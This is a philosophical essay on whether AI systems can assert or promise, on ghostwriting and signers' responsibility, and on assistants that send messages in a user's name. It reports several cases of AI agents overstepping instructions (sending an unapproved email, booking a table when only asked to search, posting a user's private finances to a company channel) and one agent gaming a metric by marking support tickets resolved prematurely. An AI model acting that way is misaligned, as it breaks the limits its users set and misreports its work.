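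A personal assistant of 2026 does better than the older chatbots on the first two elements. It can keep its name and memory from week to week, so Maya's client can notice that the dates it gives tend to slip. If the client complains, the assistant can store the complaint and give later dates in future. The chatbots that Butlin and Viebahn discussed got their corrections during training from raters, not from the people they later misled. It is less clear what the client is keeping track of, since the company can replace the model behind "Maya's assistant" while the name and stored memories stay the same. That may not matter much, because people also keep track of a firm's reliability while its staff come and go. But a firm's owners and employees lose something when customers leave.

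There is only a little evidence on the third element. Daily Nous (2025), a news site for philosophers, reported that Anthropic had published a welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models, which found that Claude had consistent behavioural preferences. Eleos AI, which Butlin runs with Rob Long, did part of the assessment. Consistent preferences are some reason to think that a system cares about something, but they don't show that it cares about being believed. If an assistant prefers some tasks to others, a client's distrust is bad for it only if the distrust means it gets fewer of the tasks it prefers, or if it minds being distrusted.

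*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and asked the model about its state. In some scenarios, models noticed the concept and named it correctly. So when an assistant writes "I'm not sure about Friday", the sentence could reflect something inside the system. But a system could detect its own states without any of them mattering to it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no such experiment could show that an AI undertakes commitments, because doing so requires a position among people who challenge one another and bear the consequences when others stop believing them. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI this position. One can imagine an assistant that forfeits a deposit to disappointed clients, but on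 Butlin and Viebahn's account it would also have to mind losing the money.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that language models can assert, but for a moral reason. A cooperative speaker respects the hearer by caring about getting things right for them, and a hearer who accepts this respect without returning it is "mooching". Almotahari argues that we don't owe language models this respect, so they can't be showing it to us, and that something incapable of showing it can't assert. The argument depends on the premise that we owe them nothing, which people who carry out welfare assessments evidently think is worth checking.

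If the client doesn't get the report, they will stop trusting Maya, so the risk of sanction that the message carries is hers. This fits the idea that the AI is her proxy, and Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions. But they mean a proxy that acts only as a conduit, like someone who reads out a script. A proxy who interprets the principal makes claims of their own, and so must be capable of assertion. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that current systems aren't, Maya's assistant can only be a conduit. It can pass on "I've checked the figures" to the client. When it works out "Friday" from her calendar, it is acting as an interpreter, but it can't be held responsible for the interpretation.

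### Machines as proxies

The idea that machines speak as proxies comes from Philip Nickel (2013). His model is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She does the talking, but the request and the responsibility for it are his. Nickel thought it absurd to hold a computer to a promise, and placed responsibility for what it says "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all". The daughter is an odd model for a machine, however, because she can also speak for herself, for example by asking for sweets. The example therefore shows that a proxy need not be responsible for what she says, but not that something that never speaks for itself could be a proxy.

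Green and Michel have a better argument for this. A state that taxes income at 6 percent is already committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000. A tax official who writes to ask for the money puts that commitment into words, and doesn't need the elaborate intentions that Grice described, so long as the official has authority and stays within what the state is committed to. They then consider machines in place of the official. Traffic I photographs speeding cars and posts fines to the drivers. They doubt that it asserts anything, because it has no more of a mind than an automatic till. RobotCop patrols the hard shoulder, asks drivers why they were speeding, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel conclude that it performs speech acts on behalf of the police. They claim only that such a machine is technically possible, but an assistant that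 answers a client's questions and chooses a date has much the same discretion.

Green and Michel's argument depends mainly on the condition about existing commitments, which Maya's message doesn't meet. The $3,000 follows from the tax rate and the income, but "Friday" doesn't follow from anything Maya has already committed herself to, unless her firm guarantees corrections within the week. No rule implies that she checked the figures on Monday, either. The argument covers a machine that applies its principal's policy to new cases, but an assistant needs wider authority to commit its principal to something new.

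A later version of the proxy view, by C. Arora, credits some machine statements to the machine's designers or to whoever deploys it. Williams and Bayne think the whole approach faces two problems. First, an ordinary chatbot conversation has no obvious principal. A station announcement has a human author, but nobody chose the sentences that ChatGPT produces about someone's rash. Green and Michel's police force is a clear principal, but only because it endorses in advance whatever the machine says on its behalf. The second problem builds on Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between conduits and interpreters. If chatbots are mere conduits, they are in the same class as talking clocks, which Arora accepts but Williams and Bayne find implausible. If they are interpreters, we have to show that they have the understanding, attitudes and answerability that the proxy view was supposed to do without.

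Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" is doing something like asserting, though she only partly understands the words and other people's minds, and doesn't care much about her credibility. They think chatbots also have some of the features of an asserter, or have them to some degree, though not the same ones as the toddler. Green and Michel deny that asserting comes in degrees, because they consider promising and asserting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions".

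Degrees seem right for describing what a chatbot can do, but they are less useful to Maya's client, who wants to know whether there is a promise. If Maya's two-year-old answered the phone and said "Friday!", the client might learn something but couldn't hold anyone to it. A more articulate child's answer would be better evidence of Maya's plans, but it still wouldn't bind her unless she had put the child in charge of her schedule.

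### Who answers to the hearer

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxy accounts leave nobody responsible for some statements. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes it to that friend to be right. Löhr asks who owes this to the user of "Alexa 2.0", an imaginary household assistant sold with a warning that it will need about a year to learn its owner's habits. If you order chocolate through it and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But suppose you tell it to turn the oven on at six, it says it will, and you come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and remind you that the device is still learning. Amazon sold a working product and neither controlled nor could have predicted what it would say to you, so in Löhr's view the company isn't responsible for that statement. You certainly didn't make the statement, and it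 seems odd to say that the device owes anyone anything. Löhr prefers to stretch our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots. The only alternative, Löhr concludes, is to accept that they don't speak at all, which would leave us with no words for what they do.

Löhr moves rather quickly from blame to commitment. Control and foresight matter much less to who is committed to a statement than to who deserves blame for it. A manager who puts a trainee on the phones can't predict what the trainee will tell callers either, but still has to put it right when the trainee misinforms one. Whether Amazon has taken on a similar obligation for the oven depends on what it offered its customers, and "it's still learning" sounds more like an excuse than a proof that nobody has to answer for it.

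Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from the hearer's reasons for believing what a machine says. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means accepting responsibility for justifying it to others. If machines can't be morally responsible, they can't assert or testify. Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer that something red is nearby, just as we could from a light sensor. But we are relying on our own observation of the parrot, and we can't blame it if the inference goes wrong.

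Sparrow and Flenady argue that an AI's output gives others a reason for belief only if a person vouches for it and so takes on a commitment they may have to defend. "The machine said so" may excuse the person who vouched, but it doesn't justify the claim. Communities can decide who is fit to vouch for which machines, for instance by choosing people who can tell whether a system is working and have a record of good judgement. Sparrow and Flenady think such arrangements will only ever cover up the problem. They also warn that we may unjustly hold people responsible for claims they never agreed to stand behind, or never could have.

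An AI's output seems to have some value as evidence even before anybody vouches for it. If the last twenty dates from Maya's assistant were right, the client has good reason to expect the report on Friday. But without a person behind the message, the client has nobody to complain to if the report doesn't come. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly argues that whoever asserts something in public should stake some reputation on it.

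### When a named person has appointed the system

Most of these arguments are about chatbots that talk to their own users and have no obvious principal, meaning a person they speak for. Maya's assistant talks to someone else, in the name of a person who set it up to do so, and this changes which objections matter.

The first claim to reject is that there is no principal. Green and Michel, following Nickel, usually assign a machine's speech acts to the engineers who designed it, but nobody would think that OpenAI's engineers had promised Maya's client a report. The company does influence the message, for example if its training has made the assistant too ready to reassure people. It may deserve blame for that, but its influence doesn't make it the principal.

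Löhr's gap also mostly closes. Alexa 2.0 misinformed its own owner, who had a warning in the manual. Maya's client had no manual, and it was Maya who chose the assistant. Even if the assistant can't assert anything, Maya can commit herself in advance to what it will say. Green and Michel discuss someone who asserts in October 2020 that if Biden wins the election, he will tackle the pandemic. She hasn't asserted that he will tackle it, but once he wins she is committed to that. Similarly, Maya might tell her client, "If my assistant gives you a date, you can hold me to it." When the assistant then writes "Friday", she is committed to Friday. The commitment comes entirely from what Maya said, so the assistant doesn't have to understand or intend anything, and the date could even have been picked at random.

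The gap remains for statements that no such undertaking or instruction covers. If Maya authorised her assistant to arrange meetings and it told the client that the figures were correct, she hasn't committed herself to that, and the assistant can't answer for it. A human spokesperson who exceeded her mandate would at least have made a claim of her own. Maya's authority also does little to make an expression of feeling sincere. Green and Michel point out that a machine which can't feel regret can't sincerely apologise. "I'm sorry about the delay" from Maya's assistant is a sincere apology only if Maya is sorry and wanted to say so.

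Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between conduits and interpreters still matters, but chatbots aren't too sophisticated to be mere conduits, since a very sophisticated system can still deliver a message. The problem is the details it adds, because only Maya can defend its view of what she meant. Sparrow and Flenady's worry about injustice also remains. Maya is very well placed to vouch for "I checked the figures on Monday", since it is about her, but only if she knows that the assistant is going to say it. If she has never looked at what it sends and couldn't tell whether it was working properly, she has appointed it without being fit to vouch for it.

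### Instrument, spokesperson or speaker

We can think of the AI in Maya's case as an instrument, a spokesperson or a speaker. An instrument is something Maya uses to produce words, which is how the law has mostly treated computer programs. A spokesperson exercises some judgement of its own in a role that Maya gave it. A speaker makes assertions and answers for them itself.

| Version | Instrument | Spokesperson | Speaker in its own right |
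|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, Maya reads and sends | Maya asserts and promises | Maya asserts and promises; the AI only helped with the wording | Maya asserts and promises; the AI at most made a suggestion to her |
| Assistant sends under her name, unread | Maya is committed if something she did earlier covers the statement; otherwise nobody asserts it | Doubtful, because the client doesn't know that there is a spokesperson | The assistant makes the statements while posing as Maya |
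| Assistant writes as "Maya's assistant" | As for the unread message, except that the client knows how the words were produced | Maya asserts and promises through the assistant, within its mandate | The assistant reports what Maya did and gives its own word about Friday |
| Clone speaks on a call | As for the unread message, with her voice added | Doubtful, because a spokesperson would say "Maya checked", not "I checked" | The clone makes the statements while posing as Maya, unless the client knows what it is |

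The models give the same result for the message that Maya reads and sends. For the other versions, the instrument model requires the fewest assumptions about AI, and with an advance undertaking like Maya's it can explain how she is bound by words she never saw. Its weakness is that the assistant's judgement has no standing of its own. If the client asks what Maya meant by "corrected", the assistant's answer counts only if something Maya did also covers it.

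The spokesperson model handles such follow-up questions better, because interpreting the principal is part of a spokesperson's job. But it fits only the openly labelled version well, and on Butlin and Viebahn's view current systems cannot meet its requirements. One could relax these and require only that the assistant reliably track Maya's wishes and correct itself when she objects, while she answers for the results. That would be close to Nickel's picture of a father who answers for his daughter's errand, though the less a proxy can answer for itself, the more it looks like an instrument.

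The speaker model has the least support at present, mainly because nobody has shown that an assistant has anything to lose by being wrong. If Maya's assistant did turn out to be a speaker, the client could ask it "How do you know?" and expect it to defend its own report about her. But that would not by itself release Maya from what the assistant said, just as Obama was still committed to the statement even though Kevin Lewis was a speaker too.

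## Ghostwriting: when signing another's words makes them one's own

If Maya reads the AI's draft and sends it herself, it matters much less whether the AI can assert anything, because she is the one telling the client something, in words she didn't compose. People already had this kind of help in classical Athens, where a man with a court case could buy a speech from a professional such as Lysias and deliver it as his own. Lysias gave each client a style that suited him, and Bruss (2011) explains in *Ghosting Authenticity* that these portraits of his clients were lifelike enough to help hide the speechwriter's involvement.

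A ghostwriter writes "I" for somebody else to say and stays out of view, whereas a spokesperson speaks openly and refers to the principal by name. A spokesperson needs authority before she speaks, but ghostwritten words become the signer's after they are written, through adoption. Adoption means making another's words one's own by signing, sending or endorsing them, and it doesn't require the writer to have any special status. If someone finds a stranger's unsent letter complaining about the buses, agrees with all of it, and sends it to the council under her own name, the complaint is hers even if she stole the letter. A language model can therefore be a ghostwriter even if it means nothing by its words.

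### Bormann's charge

Ernest Bormann, an American scholar of speech, attacked ghostwriting in two articles. The first, in 1960, was about the problems it causes critics, who study speeches partly to learn about the speakers. The second, in 1961, was about ethics. According to *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024), Bormann called the practice "unethical and deceitful" and compared it to plagiarism. People may vote for a candidate because a speech is well informed and funny, and if somebody else wrote it, they have judged the candidate by that writer's knowledge and humor.

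Speechwriters' own stories give this charge some support. Alan Perlman had been at General Motors for a few weeks in the 1980s when he had to write a speech for the chairman, Roger Smith. He asked the head of public relations what the chairman should say, and was told to give him a first draft. Perlman told Bruss that people then saw the chairman as intellectually impressive, and that "I helped produce that."

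The usual defence of ghostwriting, which Świątczak-Wasilewska examines, is that executives are too busy to write, that hiring a writer is like hiring an accountant, and that audiences know about it anyway. An American speechwriter in her survey tells sceptics that they wouldn't take out their own gall bladder either. But patients don't claim to have done the surgery themselves, and Bormann objected to speakers taking credit for words they didn't write. An executive with no time to write speeches could also give fewer of them. So the defence depends mostly on what the audience knows.

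Audiences know in a general way that politicians use speechwriters. In *Ghosting Politics*, Richardson (2017), who used to write for the Canadian party leader Jack Layton, calls speechwriters "the open secret of politics". Yet Świątczak-Wasilewska cites another scholar's observation that most speeches would lose much of their effect if the speaker ended by thanking the speechwriter. If listeners had already allowed for the writer, it is odd that a reminder would do harm. Perhaps they forget about speechwriters while they are listening, in which case Bormann has a point. Or perhaps they are like a theatre audience, who know that there is a playwright but don't want the actors to stop and mention him. Both explanations are probably partly true.

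This deception concerns the speaker's talents. A voter who wrongly thinks a senator wrote her own jokes can still hold her to what she said about taxes.

Most of the twenty speechwriters in the survey rejected Bormann's view, as one would expect from people who write speeches for a living. One called it "ridiculous" and another "stupid". More informatively, some did see a problem when the speaker and the writer had hardly worked together, or when the speaker delivered a text that lobbyists had written. One respondent described "hours and hours of dialogue" with a boss who, the respondent said, had never said anything he didn't believe.

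The Professional Speechwriters Association's *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics* admits in its preamble that the work "is and always will be ethically fraught". Under the code, speechwriters must take responsibility for their sources, including AI, and share them as fully as the client expects. They must also keep the client's affairs confidential and confront a client who asks for misleading or false material. The code does not require anyone to tell the audience that the speech had a writer. It includes a general duty to serve listeners as well as the speaker, but otherwise the audience is protected mainly by the writer's willingness to object.

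### Keating and Watson

On 10 December 1992, Australian prime minister Paul Keating spoke at Redfern Park in Sydney about what settlers had done to the country's Indigenous people. "We took the traditional lands and smashed the traditional way of life," he said. He was the first sitting prime minister to take responsibility for this. His speechwriter, Don Watson, published a memoir in 2002, and according to Richardson, Keating never forgave him for it.

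In Watson's version, politicians own the speeches their speechwriters write. Keating read this speech over breakfast, delivered it without changing a word, and probably understood better than Watson what saying it would mean. Keating replied in a newspaper in 2010 that Watson could not claim the speeches' sentiments or authority as his own.

The two men disagree about who deserves the credit, and to some extent about which of them was the author in Goffman's sense, but they agree that Keating was the one who spoke to the crowd. If Watson had read out the same sentences, they would have been a writer's opinion about history. From Keating they were an acknowledgement by the head of the government, which Watson couldn't have given however well he wrote. Richardson thinks this acknowledgement made possible the apology that a later prime minister, Kevin Rudd, gave in 2008 to the Stolen Generations,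 Indigenous people whom the authorities had taken from their families as children.

### What the signer has to do

The speech became Keating's own because he read and understood it, could have changed it, and then delivered it where people would hold him to it.

Reading the text matters because to assert something is to present it as true, which nobody can do without knowing what it is. Suppose I sign a letter in Finnish, which I can't read, because a friend tells me it is a thank-you note. If the letter also says that a bridge is safe, I haven't told anyone so in the way that Keating told the crowd about the land. But a signature normally indicates that the signer has read the text, so readers may hold me to the whole letter, and I could be in trouble if someone drives over the bridge. Signing is therefore enough to make a person answerable for words she hasn't fully made her own.

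The signer should also be able to defend the words. Someone who signs words she can't defend has still made the assertion, but she shouldn't have.

What the audience knows also matters. A student who buys an essay, studies it, and could defend every line in an oral exam has still cheated. The claims in the essay are his, and the teacher can argue with him about them. But the teacher also takes the essay as evidence that the student can write one. When readers know that help is usual, they don't draw that conclusion, and the signer doesn't mislead them by not mentioning it.

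How strictly we should apply these conditions depends on what readers want to learn from the signature. People listening to a political speech mainly want to know where the speaker stands, so she need only understand the position, accept it, and be able to defend it with her staff's help.

A love letter is different. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian loves Roxane but can't write, so Cyrano writes his letters for him. Christian could stand behind their main claim, that he loves her, but Roxane falls in love with the mind she finds in the letters, and that mind isn't Christian's. A printed card with a poem in it, by contrast, deceives nobody, because everyone can see that the buyer only chose and signed it.

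Apologies are harder to classify. "I was wrong to leave you to deal with it alone" is an assertion, and whoever sends it has admitted the fault even if a friend suggested the sentence. But people who have been wronged usually want to know whether the other person understands what she did, and finding the words is one way to show that. If the sentence came from a friend, the reader gives the sender credit for the friend's insight. This needn't ruin the apology, because the sender may read the friend's sentence and realise for the first time that it is true. Sending it without having thought about it would be much worse. A company's lawyers can write its apology without much loss, since customers mostly want an admission and a refund.

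### Scientific papers and the senior author

Research papers seem to require the least writing from the person who signs. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares two professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some references. He writes a draft, she criticises it, and he revises it. She checks the argument and the citations, then signs as senior author without having written a word. Jones does the same with a language model, also called Charlie, and declares that she used it.

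Hurshman and colleagues argue that if Smith is an author, so is Jones, because they contributed the same things. Smith meets the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which many fields accept. Under these criteria, an author must contribute substantially to the design of the work or to the data, draft the text or review it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. Excluding Jones would also mean excluding many senior scientists.

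This argument is convincing about contribution but weaker about who answers for the paper. The human Charlie can answer for his own part of the work, and has a reputation to lose if he invented a reference, so Smith can reasonably take some things on trust. If Jones takes the same things on trust, nobody answers for them. Hurshman and colleagues see this difficulty and accept that Jones probably has to check more than Smith does. They suggest that if she does, she may be more of an author than Smith. But the argument was that the two professors are equally authors because they do the same things, and doing the same things may not be enough for Jones.

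Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, objects to the accountability rule. In large medical studies, many of the listed authors understand only their own part, and sometimes no one can answer for the whole. Levy thinks journals could drop the rule, which might allow AI systems to be authors; enforce it, which would demote many human authors; or make each author accountable only for their own contribution, which would change current practice least. The last option would suit Smith and Charlie, who could divide their paper between them. Jones can be an author, as Hurshman and colleagues say, but she has to be able to answer for her whole paper because she has nobody to divide it with.

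Another possible way to spread the responsibility is to treat the people and the software together as a group that answers for the text as a whole, as Ferreira (2020) proposes in *Technology-mediated communication as co-production between humans and machines*. The account of groups that Ferreira uses requires members who have committed themselves to the group's decisions, and Ferreira says we may count the software as one of the group's resources instead of as a member. In Jones's case that leaves a group with one member, so the responsibility comes back to her. Ferreira's example also shows why that member has to read the text. An early language model, GPT-2, wrote a news story about unicorns with four horns, a mistake that any English speaker would notice, but only by reading the story.

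Journal rules mostly fit this picture. Under the ICMJE's 2026 recommendations, as summarised in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), authors may use AI for drafting if they disclose it, an AI can't be an author, and hiding its use may be misconduct. The preprint server arXiv decided in 2023 that people who sign a paper are fully responsible for it "irrespective of how the contents were generated", a policy quoted in *What should it mean to be an author of a scientific paper?* (2023).

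*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports that authors often don't disclose their use of LLMs. It also warns that people who leave the writing to a model and only proofread passively can miss sloppy arguments, because writing is part of how they think. If this is right, a signer who only reads the text is less able to spot such arguments than one who writes it, and has to make up for it by reading more critically.

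### Court filings

A lawyer who files a written argument tells the court that the cases it cites exist. In December 2024 a lawyer in Alberta filed one that a contractor had drafted. The other side couldn't find seven of the cases, six of them supposedly decisions of the court hearing the appeal. The lawyer had banned AI tools at his firm, according to Canadian Lawyer's *ABCA says lawyer who banned firm from using AI tools responsible*. The contractor assured him that he hadn't used one, which the lawyer later thought might have been a lie. Hamilton (2025), in *The Alberta Court of Appeal Weighs in on the use of AI*, lists the lawyer's other explanations: the contractor had delivered late, the lawyer had been ill and very busy, and it was the holiday season.

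In *Reddy v Saroya* (2026), the Alberta Court of Appeal ordered the lawyer to pay $17,550 of the other side's costs personally, relying on the principle that the lawyer whose name is on a document is ultimately responsible for what it says. He called his mistake inadvertent, but the judges pointed out that the court's rules require a link to every case or a copy of it. If he had followed them, he would have discovered at once that nearly half the cases on his list didn't exist. When the other side first asked about those cases, he had also suggested typing errors without looking into it properly.

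This principle applies regardless of who or what did the writing, or what the writer told the signer. It also applies to people who aren't lawyers. Fairhurst and Roberts (2026), in *To prompt or not to prompt*, describe a woman in Alberta who represented herself, cited three cases that didn't exist, and had to pay $500. A later litigant had to pay each set of opponents $1,000. The strict rule makes sense in court because the judge and the other side have to act on the document, and searching for nonexistent cases wastes much of their time.

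A signer can also read a document, believe what it says, and still get into trouble. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on misinformation, gave a sworn declaration for Minnesota's attorney general in a case about a state law against election deepfakes. He used the language model GPT-4o to help draft it. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), Hancock had typed "cite" in brackets to remind himself to add references later, and he didn't notice when the model filled them in. Two of the cited articles did not exist, and a third had the wrong authors. For one of these three citations, he had meant to cite an article of his own.

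Hancock told the court that he had written and reviewed the substance and stood "firmly behind each of the claims". The plaintiffs' lawyers published his statement as the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Acknowledgment of AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Declaration*. The claims about deepfakes were his by the conditions above, because he understood them, believed them, and said that current research supported them all. The references were different, because he had signed them without checking where they came from.

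In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison*. She accepted that the mistake was innocent but excluded all of Hancock's testimony anyway, because the false references had destroyed his credibility. It particularly troubled her that he normally used software to check citations in his academic articles but hadn't done so for a document he signed under penalty of perjury. The court had reason to exclude the testimony even if everything he said about deepfakes was true, because a court consults an expert on claims it can't easily judge for itself, and the references are one of the few things it can check.

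Checking that the sources exist may not be enough either. In March 2026 a judge of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice (2026) considered a filing that cited real cases correctly but attributed invented quotations to them. The lawyer denied having used AI, but the quotations were false whether or not he had.

Courts are less consistent about blame. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, a law firm partner added five invented citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's drafts. The colleague checked the changes for facts, grammar and style, then signed. Another partner had only skimmed one of the two documents. The partner who had used ChatGPT asked to take all the blame, but the judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and reported them to the state bar. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, agree that whoever signs a filing is responsible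 for its contents, but they doubt the judge's view that trusting an experienced partner's edits is close to bad faith. They are probably right, because someone can be answerable for an error without deserving severe punishment for it. When lawyers from two firms filed false citations in another case that year, the court made the firms pay $31,000 but punished no individual.

### From a careful reading to a glance

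Maya's email isn't sworn, and her client mostly wants to plan a meeting. Suppose she reads the draft carefully, remembers checking the figures on Monday, confirms from her calendar that Friday is realistic, and presses send. She has told the client that she checked the figures and has promised the report, just as if she had typed every word. The client may not know that an AI wrote the draft, but few people expect a colleague to have composed every routine email alone, and the client isn't using the email to judge how Maya writes.

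Now suppose she reads more quickly. She sees that the message is about the corrected report but misses "Friday". On Ludwig's account, a principal who speaks through a spokesperson can disavow details she didn't intend. Maya shouldn't have the same freedom. The client had no sign that anyone else had chosen the words, and "Friday" was on Maya's screen when she pressed send. She can write again to apologize and change the date, but she can't say the original date wasn't hers.

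If she only glances at the draft, sees the client's name and a polite opening, and sends it, she doesn't know that it mentions the figures. It would be a stretch to say that she has told the client about them in the full sense. She is still answerable for the message, for much the same reason as the lawyer in Alberta. She sent it as her own, and the client was entitled to assume that she had read it. Whether she has lied if it is false is another question. The message differs from one she never opened mainly because she chose to send this particular text.

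Even when Maya reads the whole draft, she may approve a claim she would not have made herself. The draft says "I checked the figures on Monday", which sounds right to her because she did open the spreadsheet on Monday. If she had written the email, she might have said that she "looked over" the figures. Accepting a plausible sentence is easier than noticing that it claims slightly too much, and language models are very good at writing plausible sentences. In *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in research, where a scholar may come to believe that an idea from the model was originally his own. To read carefully, Maya has to compare each sentence with what she actually did.

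### What changes when the ghostwriter is an AI

The most obvious change AI brings to ghostwriting is the cost. Prime ministers and car companies used to have ghostwriters, and audiences knew roughly who was likely to have one. Now anyone can have help with a condolence letter or a school essay, so readers have to guess who did. Hurshman and colleagues mention benefits for researchers who can't afford assistants and for those who have to publish in a language that isn't their own. But conventions about what help is usual take time to form, and until they do, a reader may credit a signer with work that the signer didn't do.

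Volume probably matters more for adoption. It was already a problem for public figures before AI. Richardson quotes the scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson's remark that they feel compelled to give more speeches than they can think up and write themselves. But a human writer could produce only so much in a day, and often had to talk to the client first. An AI can produce drafts from a one-line instruction faster than anyone can read them. The signer then has less influence on what each draft says and less time to review it.

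An AI is also a weaker check on the signer than a human ghostwriter. A human speechwriter can tell the client that a claim is false, as the speechwriters' code requires, and can resign if the client insists. One who feels badly treated may write a memoir. Claiming credit for another person's paper used to require at least that person's silence. With a language model, as Earp and colleagues put it, "The LLM will not call foul." This is a little too strong, since a model can refuse a request or point out that a claim has no source. But a drafting model has no career to protect and won't usually be there later to say what the signer knew. Human ghostwriters are imperfect safeguards too. Confidentiality keeps most of them quiet, and the contractor in Alberta may have lied to the one person who was relying on him.

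### Who has to be told

If readers can no longer tell when an AI ghostwrote a text, one solution is for authors to disclose it. Earp and colleagues want every scholarly paper to include a statement about AI use, even if the authors used none, so that such statements become normal. They oppose a stricter proposal to make authors submit all their prompts and the model's answers, a kind of record that nobody requires of conversations between human co-authors. They argue that dishonest authors could easily get round the requirement, while honest ones might experiment less if they knew that strangers would read everything they had typed.

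A bare statement of AI use tells readers little. Earp and colleagues discuss an academic who publishes papers with a note saying that ChatGPT partly generated the text and that he edited it. Readers can't tell whether he rewrote nearly all of it or only corrected a few commas. For most purposes, they need to know whether he checked the paper and can defend it. Earp and colleagues therefore propose that all authors also explain how they meet the criteria for authorship.

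The European Union's AI Act lets human review and editorial responsibility take the place of disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes that text to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that it is artificially generated or altered. One exception applies if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor has reviewed it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it.

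The exception matches the idea of adoption quite closely, but the Article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. A newspaper could therefore face the same doubts as Maya does when she only glances at her draft. The labeling duty doesn't apply to her email to one client, because the email isn't published to inform the public. If her firm let an assistant post articles about public spending on its website and nobody read them first, the firm would have to label them.

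## Assistants that send messages their users never read

If Maya's assistant writes the message and sends it from her account without showing it to her, she can't first adopt a draft as her own. When the message goes out, its two sentences can be hers only because of something she did earlier, perhaps just typing a short instruction.

In the summer of 2026, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported that an assistant called Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, calls this a breach of trust, although Stanton described the email as innocuous. Stanton disconnected her email account from the assistant, according to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026). Another investor, Jason Yeh, asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table,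 and Yeh ended up with a $200 cancellation fee. He had plainly asked it only to look for a table, but many instructions are harder to interpret.

### Three instructions, one message

Suppose the client has asked whether the corrected report is still on track. Maya might dictate both sentences and tell the assistant to send them unchanged. She might type only "confirm the deadline", or the assistant might be following a standing instruction to "keep my clients happy". The client receives the same words in all three cases.

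| Instruction | What Maya intended | What she asserts | What she may disavow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send these sentences" | Those words, to this client, now | Both sentences | Any change to the wording, the recipient or the timing |
| "Confirm the deadline" | That the client should know Friday still stands | That the report will come by Friday | The sentence about the figures |
| "Keep my clients happy" | A contented client, by whatever message | Nothing specific, though she may be committed to the date | The sentence about the figures, if she corrects it promptly |

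When Maya dictates the sentences, it doesn't matter that she never sees the email, because she already knows what is in it. The assistant only delivers it, but delivery can go wrong. If the assistant holds the message over a weekend, "Monday" and "Friday" will refer to different days from the ones she meant, and a true statement may become false. If it sends the message to a different client, she hasn't told that client anything, even though every word is hers.

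*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to report each month on his personal bank accounts. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat of his agents called "My Personal Exec Team". Instead, it posted the first report, with his balance, savings and biggest expenses of the month, in the "Exec-team" channel on Slack, his company's messaging service. His head of product thought Mac had written the post and told him that he had probably meant to share the company's balance. Nothing suggests that the figures were wrong, but Mac hadn't told his colleagues about his savings, because he had meant the report only for himself.

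Maya's instruction, "Confirm the deadline", settles what she wants to say and leaves the wording open. "You will have the corrected report by Friday" carries out that instruction, so she asserts it. The sentence saying the figures were checked makes a separate claim she didn't ask for, which the assistant may have added because a confirmation sounds better with a reason attached. Maya can disavow it, or let it stand if she did check the figures. But the client can't tell which sentence she asked for. Maya may be honest when she explains that she only told the assistant to confirm the date, but that won't help a client who has already told the board that somebody checked the figures.

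The instruction "Keep my clients happy" has no content that a message could get right or wrong. In Austin's terms, it specifies an effect on the hearer and leaves the choice of speech act to the assistant. Maya seems to assert some of what the assistant writes but not all of it, even though she had none of it in mind and left everything to the assistant, because different sentences need different things from her. She can let the assistant decide a delivery date, but she can't make it true that she checked the figures on Monday by letting the assistant say so. To say that, the assistant needs evidence, such as a record of her working on the spreadsheet, and a broad instruction provides none.

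The instruction also sets a goal that false statements can achieve. A client who reads "I checked the figures on Monday" will be happy for a while whether or not anyone checked them. Mittal and colleagues collected user complaints, including one from a user who had measured an agent by how quickly it resolved customer-support tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before the customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

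Under some proposals, the assistant would infer the user's views. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book about AI and democracy, imagines a proxy that learns a voter's preferences and might eventually vote for them. It wouldn't need to ask when the voter's past behaviour made their position clear, and it could check more often with people who are less tolerant of mistakes. Such a proxy might predict very accurately what Maya would say about a new tax, but she would not have said it. Similarly, an assistant that correctly predicts she would confirm Friday still needs her authority to confirm it.

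### Credit for the good messages

Maya seems to benefit from the vague instruction. She accepts the client's thanks for her quick reply when a message is welcome, but if one turns out to be false, she points out that she never told the assistant to write it. She also has a reason not to read her sent mail, because a principal's silence endorses a statement only if she knows about it.

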